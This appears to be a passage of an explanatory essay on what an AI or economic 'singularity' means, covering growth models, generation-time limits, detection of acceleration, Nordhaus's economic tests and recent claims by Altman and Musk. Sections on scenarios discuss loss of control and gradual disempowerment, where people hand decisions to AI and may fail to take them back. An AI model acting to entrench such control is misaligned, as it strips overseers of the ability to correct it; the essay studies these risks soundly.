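Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if trips around the feedback loop shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time, and the improvements don't run out. Larger improvements can't make up for trips that shorten too slowly.

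Two of Ord's examples show that a process without a singularity can grow much faster than one with a singularity. In the first, the *n*th trip around the loop takes 1/*n* months and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* has 620 digits after about two months, but it never reaches infinity. In the second, the *n*th trip takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 months, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This produces a singularity after about 101 months, but *A* is only about 70 halfway there and about 460 with a month to go, so most people would worry far more about the first process.

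A falling doubling time is therefore not enough for a singularity either. The doubling time can shrink towards zero while each trip around the feedback loop still takes a year, if each trip brings a much larger improvement than the last.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which each cycle is shorter than the last. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI researchers running on those computers took over the work of speeding them up, the first doubling would still take two years. The researchers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would reach infinity.

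Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Time since the start | Speed in Solomonoff's example | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed if every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
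| 5 years | – | 512 | 4 |
| 10 years | – | 537 million | 32 |

The minimum turns the singularity into exponential growth, with speed multiplying by 16 every year. But the histories with and without the minimum are identical for the first three years and nine months. During that time, an observer couldn't use the record of speeds to tell which history they were in, and would have to know how quickly a factory can work.

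A singularity doesn't require each doubling to take half as long as the one before. Moravec later showed that one still follows if the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast. The sums in the earlier table show why.

Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to go through phases like those in the third column. Progress would begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortened each trip around the feedback loop, and settle into a much faster exponential once the trips could get no shorter. Later it would flatten as AI approached some ceiling. The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence, because a design could exhaust its training data or the potential of its hardware first.

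None of this makes rapid improvement safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### When perfection looks like infinity

Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and engineers cut that rate by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure starts at ten, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. The curve is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's, even though reliability only rose steadily from 90 to 100 per cent.

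Ord borrows a distinction from physics for such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole has a singularity at the centre that remains in any coordinates, and another at the edge that physicists eventually recognised as a product of the coordinates he used. The infinity in tasks per failure is like the one at the edge, because it disappears when you measure success as a percentage.

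METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. A system that reliable might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that growth in a measure of this kind would make generation times collapse, because it tracks how long a system can work without going wrong, not how fast it works.

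Many explosion models track the efficiency of AI software. Even if that efficiency went to infinity, AI might still do badly at work whose results are hard to check.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A true singularity would appear on either scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity may not look faster than exponential on a logarithmic scale.

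### What the economists could reply

Ord's results apply to every model in which feedback acts instantly, including the one behind Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation. If research or production has a minimum generation time that nothing can bypass, output cannot reach infinity in six years or any other finite time.

The economists could answer that they never meant infinity literally, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field means it that way. A continuous model may be accurate while its doubling times are well above the minimum generation time. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum, the model is exactly right up to a 16-fold increase. With a one-week minimum, it would be right up to a 128-fold increase, and speed would then double every week. An economy growing at anywhere near that pace would have changed beyond recognition, whatever happened afterwards.

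They could also point out that thousands of research projects overlap. If 100 teams each need three months for a project but finish on different days, total progress looks smooth. This supports using a smooth curve, but it doesn't make a singularity possible, because each team still waits three months for its own results. Ord finds that a smooth equation in which improvements take effect after a fixed delay cannot reach infinity either.

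A better defence of the continuous model is that generation times might keep falling for a long time. Forethought's researchers have considered AI that speeds up its own training, so that each new model arrives sooner than the last. They don't claim this could continue for ever, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum. But if that minimum is a few hours, a continuous model could be accurate over a very large range of progress.

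The thresholds for acceleration in Davidson and colleagues' model still matter, but its dates are less certain. A new chip design can't speed up research until a factory has made the chips, and adding that delay would probably make the model's rapid growth start later.

### Limits from power and money

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for limits that a data centre's operator could measure. In their model,

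rate of improvement ≤ Φ(*I*) × φ

Here *I* is the AI's capability, and φ depends on how much information its hardware can process each second. Φ(*I*) is how much capability rises per unit of that processing. Electric power, memory bandwidth and the connections that carry data in and out each limit φ, and the lowest limit applies.

Heat matters too, because cooling uses some of the power and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Today's chips are far from that minimum, which would let a gigawatt erase about 350 billion billion billion bits a second at room temperature. Memory and data connections would limit a real data centre much sooner.

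Jafari and colleagues prove that capability can't reach infinity at a finite date if φ stays bounded and Φ(*I*) grows no faster than in proportion to *I*. Bounding φ isn't enough on its own. Suppose a data centre's power supply never grows, but each doubling of capability lets its software get four times as much improvement from the same processing. Φ is then proportional to *I*², so the theorem doesn't apply, however small the power supply. Researchers disagree about whether software in the research loop can keep improving this way on a fixed stock of chips, and measuring power use can't settle the question.

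The financial limit has the same form as the growth equation. If a company's capital rises by 1 per cent, its new investment rises by ζ per cent. Jafari and colleagues find that capital goes to infinity only if ζ is above one and the company starts with enough capital for new investment to exceed the value of the equipment that wears out. For example, suppose ζ is 2 and a company with $100 billion of capital attracts $20 billion of investment a year while $30 billion of its equipment wears out, so its capital shrinks. With $200 billion, it would attract $80 billion while $60 billion of its equipment wore out, so its capital would grow faster and faster.

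Enthusiastic stock investors might give an AI company a ζ above one for a few years, but this couldn't last because the company's spending would outgrow the economy that pays for it. A ζ below one wouldn't rule out every singularity, however, because in the framework's equations, strong enough feedback through algorithms can drive capability to infinity even if resources stay fixed.

The framework is also open to Ord's objections. It starts with separate rounds of improvement and then lets the time between them shrink to zero, which assumes away any minimum generation time. Its standard measure of capability compares a model's errors on a set of benchmarks with the lowest errors possible. Once a model makes only unavoidable errors, that measure can't rise any further, so capability has a maximum even with unlimited power. (Jafari and colleagues also count an infinite *rate* of improvement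 at a finite level as a singularity, which the maximum doesn't exclude.)

They propose testing for runaway growth by measuring how the rate of improvement responds to capability and checking whether this elasticity is above one. The result can depend even on where the scale starts, although they state that it doesn't depend on how much weight each benchmark gets. If a score grows by 10 per cent a year, the elasticity is one. Adding 100 points to every score gives the same progress an elasticity of two when the original score is 100. Operators could still usefully record power, bandwidth and benchmark results, but they shouldn't treat an elasticity above one as an alarm without checking it on other scales.

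### A singularity with an uncertain date

Most explosion models give a single date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead model improvements as arriving at random. Each improvement multiplies the quality of AI software by a fixed factor, and the better the software, the sooner the next one arrives on average. They illustrate the model with Chan and colleagues' central estimates, with the first doubling taking about 4.5 months, but stress that the resulting dates are not forecasts.

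In this model, chance affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does. Software quality is certain to reach infinity at some finite date if Forethought's version of *r* is above one, and otherwise never does. How uncertain the date is depends on the size of the improvements.

| Effect of each improvement | Average months to the singularity | Range that contains the date 90% of the time | Chance that it comes within a year |
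|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% better | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits cancel out when there are many small improvements, but when there are a few large ones, a single long wait near the start can delay everything. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, which has both small adjustments and occasional major inventions.

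As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. When each improvement is a doubling, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time would therefore have to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, so even a government that started at the beginning would have less than a 95 per cent chance.

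Uncertainty about *r* matters even more for late dates. Li and colleagues take one published range for *r*, from 0.73 to 2.09, and calculate a 74 per cent chance that *r* is above one. If it is, the median wait in the model without chance is 17 months, but the wait has a 15 per cent probability of exceeding five years and a 7 per cent probability of exceeding ten. The *average* wait is infinite, because *r* might be so close to one that acceleration takes practically for ever to build up. A forecaster who accepts this model should therefore give a median and a range rather than an average date.

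Li and colleagues prove that if AI improvements start to help research only after a fixed deployment delay, software quality never reaches infinity, however high *r* is. With a three-month delay and their central values, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better about half a year later. The proof assumes that every AI improvement is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some take effect at once.

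Moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety, could also prevent the singularity, but only if the share moved kept rising. With the central values, permanently moving half of them would make the wait for the singularity about 2.6 times as long. To turn the singularity into exponential growth, the share would have to reach 47 per cent when software was ten times better than today and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times better. Even then, safety research might not keep up. Li and colleagues give an example in which it falls ever further behind even though almost all the researchers end up working on it.

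### How soon could an observer tell?

Li and colleagues also calculate how long it would take to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. They imagine an observer who sees every improvement and its exact date, and who knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. The observer must choose between the two explanations with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

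| Effect of each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can recognise the acceleration while more than half the expected time remains. If each improvement instead doubles software quality, the observer needs to see nine of them. By then software is 512 times better, progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start, and less than two months remain on average.

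Real observers know much less. Outsiders see model releases, benchmark scores and whatever the laboratories choose to publish, and they don't know in advance how strong an acceleration to look for. Li and colleagues show that if the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect it. Not knowing the starting pace would probably raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent, though they haven't proved that figure. People inside a laboratory, however, may know things the imaginary observer doesn't, such as which steps of research still need a person.

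Detecting that growth is accelerating also doesn't show whether it will reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued for ever, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of growth, so an elasticity above one in today's data is limited evidence for a singularity, and a value below one is limited evidence against it.

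Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). Observers could use those reports to distinguish two kinds of acceleration that look alike on a benchmark. If new models come sooner because training runs are getting shorter, the loop is speeding up. If each run still takes three months but brings a larger gain than the last, progress can become extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity.

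## Which economic changes would count as a singularity?

No statistician will ever record infinite output, so people who say that a singularity has arrived must mean one of the other definitions. They often don't say which, although an economic change can meet one definition and fail the other four. AI might change an economy in any of these ways:

- Policy shock: a government changes its tariffs on an AI system's advice, and companies build more data centres as a result.
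- Investment boom: AI lifts growth from 2 per cent a year to 4, where it stays.
- Software acceleration: AI research goes faster every year, but GDP grows at its usual rate.
- Slow transfer: companies and governments hand most of their decisions to AI while the economy grows by 2 per cent a year.
- Accelerating world growth: world output grows by more than 10 per cent a year, and the rate keeps rising.

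| Scenario | Mathematical | Growth | Intelligence explosion | Prediction horizon | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Investment boom | No | Yes, but far below Nordhaus's 20 per cent | No | No | No |
| Software acceleration | Only if software quality heads for infinity | No | Yes, if AI comes to far surpass people | Only if forecasting methods fail for good | Only if people can't stop it |
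| Slow transfer | No | No | No | No | Yes, if people try to take decisions back and fail |
| Accelerating world growth | Only if the path leads to infinity | Yes | Only if AI that designs better AI is the cause | Only if nobody can predict the path | Only if people can't stop it |

If AI advice had caused the April 2025 tariffs, and the tariffs had led companies to build more AI, that would have been a complete decision loop. It would not have been a singularity, because output would have moved to a new level and then grown at its old rate. Officials also kept control of the policy, since they exempted most computers nine days after announcing it.

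An investment boom meets the growth definition only if the higher growth lasts. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, attributes strong growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to "the continuation of the rampant AI boom" and expects growth to rely increasingly on capital spending (RTTNews, *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3*, 2026). Capital spending stops adding to growth when it stops rising. If AI instead kept growth at 4 per cent by making its users more productive, output would be seven times as large after 50 years, compared with 2.7 times at the old rate. People's lives would change enormously, but forecasters could easily predict each year's growth.

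The software acceleration would count as what Good called an intelligence explosion if the AI came to far surpass people, but an economist who looked only at GDP would see nothing unusual. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one company or small group pulls ahead, from a global one that involves the whole economy. The software acceleration could stay local for years.

The slow transfer of decisions to AI, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, doesn't involve fast growth or superhuman AI, but it could be worse for people than any of the other changes. It would count as a loss of control if people tried to take decisions back and couldn't, though a society that never tried wouldn't know whether it still could.

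The slow transfer of work to AI could also make labour productivity infinite in a meaningless sense. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, points out that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none. If AI took over every decision in a tax office, output per official would be infinite even if the office collected no more tax than before.

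The last scenario is about the world because a single country can grow by 10 per cent a year just by adopting technology from elsewhere, as China did for decades. World growth at that rate would meet the growth definition, but output might or might not be heading for infinity. If the growth rate rose by one percentage point every year, output would stay finite. If the growth rate were proportional to output, output would reach infinity ten years after growth passed 10 per cent. Two years after passing 10 per cent, growth would be 12 per cent in the first case and 12.5 per cent in the second, a difference that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

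All five scenarios, including the policy shock, can contain a feedback loop, so a loop alone doesn't make a change a singularity. The loop may fade, or it may be too small a part of the economy to raise total growth. Even a strong loop won't necessarily carry AI past human ability, make the economy unpredictable, or take control away from officials.

A dramatic change doesn't need a feedback loop either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence improves by the same amount every year. Suppose human abilities run from 95 to 100 on some scale, and AI starts at zero and gains one point a year. For 95 years it is worse than everyone, and five years later it has caught up with the best. People who hadn't been paying attention would be astonished, even though AI had improved at the same rate throughout.

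### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus's 2017 paper, a draft of the one he published in 2021, starts with how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. Software can't replace food, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials. In his model, growth keeps speeding up only if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information replaces the rest, is above one. Below one, the other inputs become weak links like the ones Jones and Tonetti describe.

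In his example, the workforce stays the same size, technical progress makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200 per cent a year, the top of his chart. Wages also rise faster and faster, although almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus first checked whether American consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly getting cheaper. Across 89 categories since 1929, those goods tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then derived six tests from the production side of his model and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The table adds newer evidence, mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

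| What would point to a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above one | Ambiguous: close to one | Mostly 0.3 to 0.7 in studies that Jones and Tonetti cite |
| Faster and faster productivity growth | No: it peaked in the 1950s | Total factor productivity grew by 1.4% in 2023, 1.3% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025 |
| A rising share of income for capital | Yes: up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | A record 47% in the third quarter of 2026 |
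| An accelerating rise in capital per unit of output | No: it had fallen slowly since 1960 | Up about 0.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, less than the average since 1987 |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, slowly | Spending on data centres has probably raised it |
| Hidden gains from computing that appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No | Output per hour in non-durable manufacturing fell by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

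Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and concluded that growth of 20 per cent a year was about a century away or more.

### What the latest figures add

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so it exaggerates short bursts. Growth was 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm business output rose by only 2.3 per cent.

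Labour productivity looks similar. According to preliminary figures, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter but by 2.1 per cent from a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, described the path in early 2026 as "steady, if unspectacular".

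The strongest evidence for Nordhaus's kind of singularity is capital's growing share of income. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53 per cent of business output, the smallest share since records began in 1947, which left 47 per cent for capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share passes 80 per cent. At the rate of increase he used, about 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take 70 years to reach that level. It would do so in the late 2090s, close to his original estimate of 2100.

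Extrapolating from shorter periods gives extreme results. GDN Online reported that labour's share fell from 53.7 to 52.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about ten years. But the agency has since revised its figures, and the fall to 52.9 per cent no longer appears in them. GDN Online also attributes the long decline partly to weaker trade unions and globalisation, so a record low is not clear evidence of automation. Nordhaus notes that his "capital" share covers everything except workers' pay, including the cost of equipment wearing out.

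Measurement problems could still be hiding some growth. The first estimate of growth for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 per cent. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices. If software is cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending has bought more of it, and measured output rises. Such changes can matter a lot for one quarter, but growth of 20 per cent a year would stay hidden only if the statistics left out nearly nine-tenths of it.

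### How much the tests can reveal

The tests are good evidence that a growth singularity hasn't begun in the US. They are much weaker evidence about whether one is coming.

The six tests overlap. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *Are we approaching the singularity*, treats them as two basic kinds of evidence. Its author considers both to be evidence against a singularity soon. Economic arguments like these would, on their own, lead the author to put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 per cent, but the author still sees a meaningful chance of one much sooner.

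A deeper problem is that Nordhaus's model leaves out AI that speeds up research. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, points out that growth in the model accelerates only because ever better capital replaces labour, while the rate of innovation stays constant. Nordhaus is open about this choice, but it means his tests would not detect a research loop until it affected output.

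He expects an approaching singularity to "flash warning signals" long before workers lose most of their share of income. His model would give such warnings because capital's share rises for decades. But in Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, most of the six tests could stay negative until shortly before the end. The generation times that Ord wants AI companies to report might give an earlier warning.

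### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

Kurzweil is one of the few believers in a singularity whose growth forecasts are old enough to check. In the January 2001 version of his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. He also expected recessions to be short and shallow, and the long-term growth rate to keep rising.

*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares this forecast with what happened. Between 2002 and 2024, annual growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic. About seven years after the essay, the US entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression. Kurzweil left the paragraph containing the forecast out of later reprints.

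In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He mainly attributes this to GDP missing most of the value of digital products, many of which are free. He estimates that the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 was worth $287 billion at the minimum wage, and that all social media gave American users more than $1 trillion in benefits a year.

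Counting even the larger figure would not make the forecast correct. $1 trillion was about 5 per cent of US output at the time, which was about $21 trillion. If that benefit had built up over 15 years, counting it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The true gain must also be smaller, because people who spend two hours a day on social media give up other things they enjoy.

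FAI suggests a simpler explanation, that each further improvement in computing is worth less to buyers than the last. It also points out that if GDP misses AI's benefits, as Kurzweil thinks it missed those of smartphones, AI could make people much better off without producing income that governments can tax. By the growth definition, that would not be a singularity.

### Claims that it has begun

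Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". Part of his case is the investment loop, in which the economic value that AI creates pays for more data centres. He expected that robots able to build other robots would extend the loop, and he called AI's help with AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement.

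Altman describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, so his definition is closest to Kurzweil's accelerating change. The evidence for the feedback loops is good, since AI companies' revenue and spending on data centres have risen sharply since he wrote. But a smooth exponential has no starting point, so by this standard the singularity could equally have begun with the transistor. Altman also wrote that humanity is past the "event horizon", which sounds like Vinge's limit on prediction, but the same essay forecasts what AI will probably do in 2026 and 2027.

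Altman describes a set of reinforcing loops, but the evidence so far doesn't meet any of the five definitions of a singularity. Productivity growth matches its average since 1947, and people still direct AI research. Altman might reply that a gentle singularity wouldn't look like one while it was happening. If so, ordinary growth can't count against his claim, and rapid progress in AI does little to support it over the view that AI is another important technology.

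Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", without defining it. His growth forecast is more useful because it can be tested. In early January 2026, FAI quoted him predicting double-digit economic growth "within 12 to 18 months", or by around the middle of 2027, and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. The best quarter so far, at 4.3 per cent, is less than half the growth he predicted for the first deadline.

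Triple-digit growth means output at least doubles in a year. If bottlenecks are as strong as Jones and Tonetti think, AI would have to take over 38 per cent of the remaining human work every year to sustain that growth.

FAI fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall well outside the model's 99 per cent range. FAI would take it as strong evidence that something had changed, unless the economy was recovering from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis. A quarter at 5 per cent would be within the normal range. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon guesses that growth will exceed 5 per cent in 2027, but FAI notes that a quarter slightly above that figure would not be evidence of a new era.

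FAI summarises a different reply to claims like Musk's, from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He expects AI to be a major source of the usual productivity growth rather than an addition to it. Computers may have done the same, keeping growth near 2 per cent when it would otherwise have slowed. If he is right, AI could already matter a great deal even though the growth statistics look ordinary.

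### Is the word worth keeping?

Sandberg reports that some critics argue for avoiding the term "singularity" because its meanings are confused. They have a good case, because Altman uses it for a smooth curve and Nordhaus for growth of 20 per cent a year, so someone who hears only that "the singularity has begun" learns almost nothing about the economy.

One argument for keeping the word "singularity" comes from its mathematical sense. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition". If a model fits the past but predicts an infinite value at a finite date, some part of it must stop holding before then. Von Foerster's population curve gave researchers a good reason to look for the part that would fail, though it couldn't show which one it was.

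Replacing the word might not help much either, because "intelligence explosion", "explosive growth" and "recursive self-improvement" also have rival definitions. It would be more useful if people who announce a singularity said what they mean by it and what would prove them wrong. Musk's growth forecast does this reasonably well, since a year of 3 per cent growth would count against it, but no statistic could refute his post on X.
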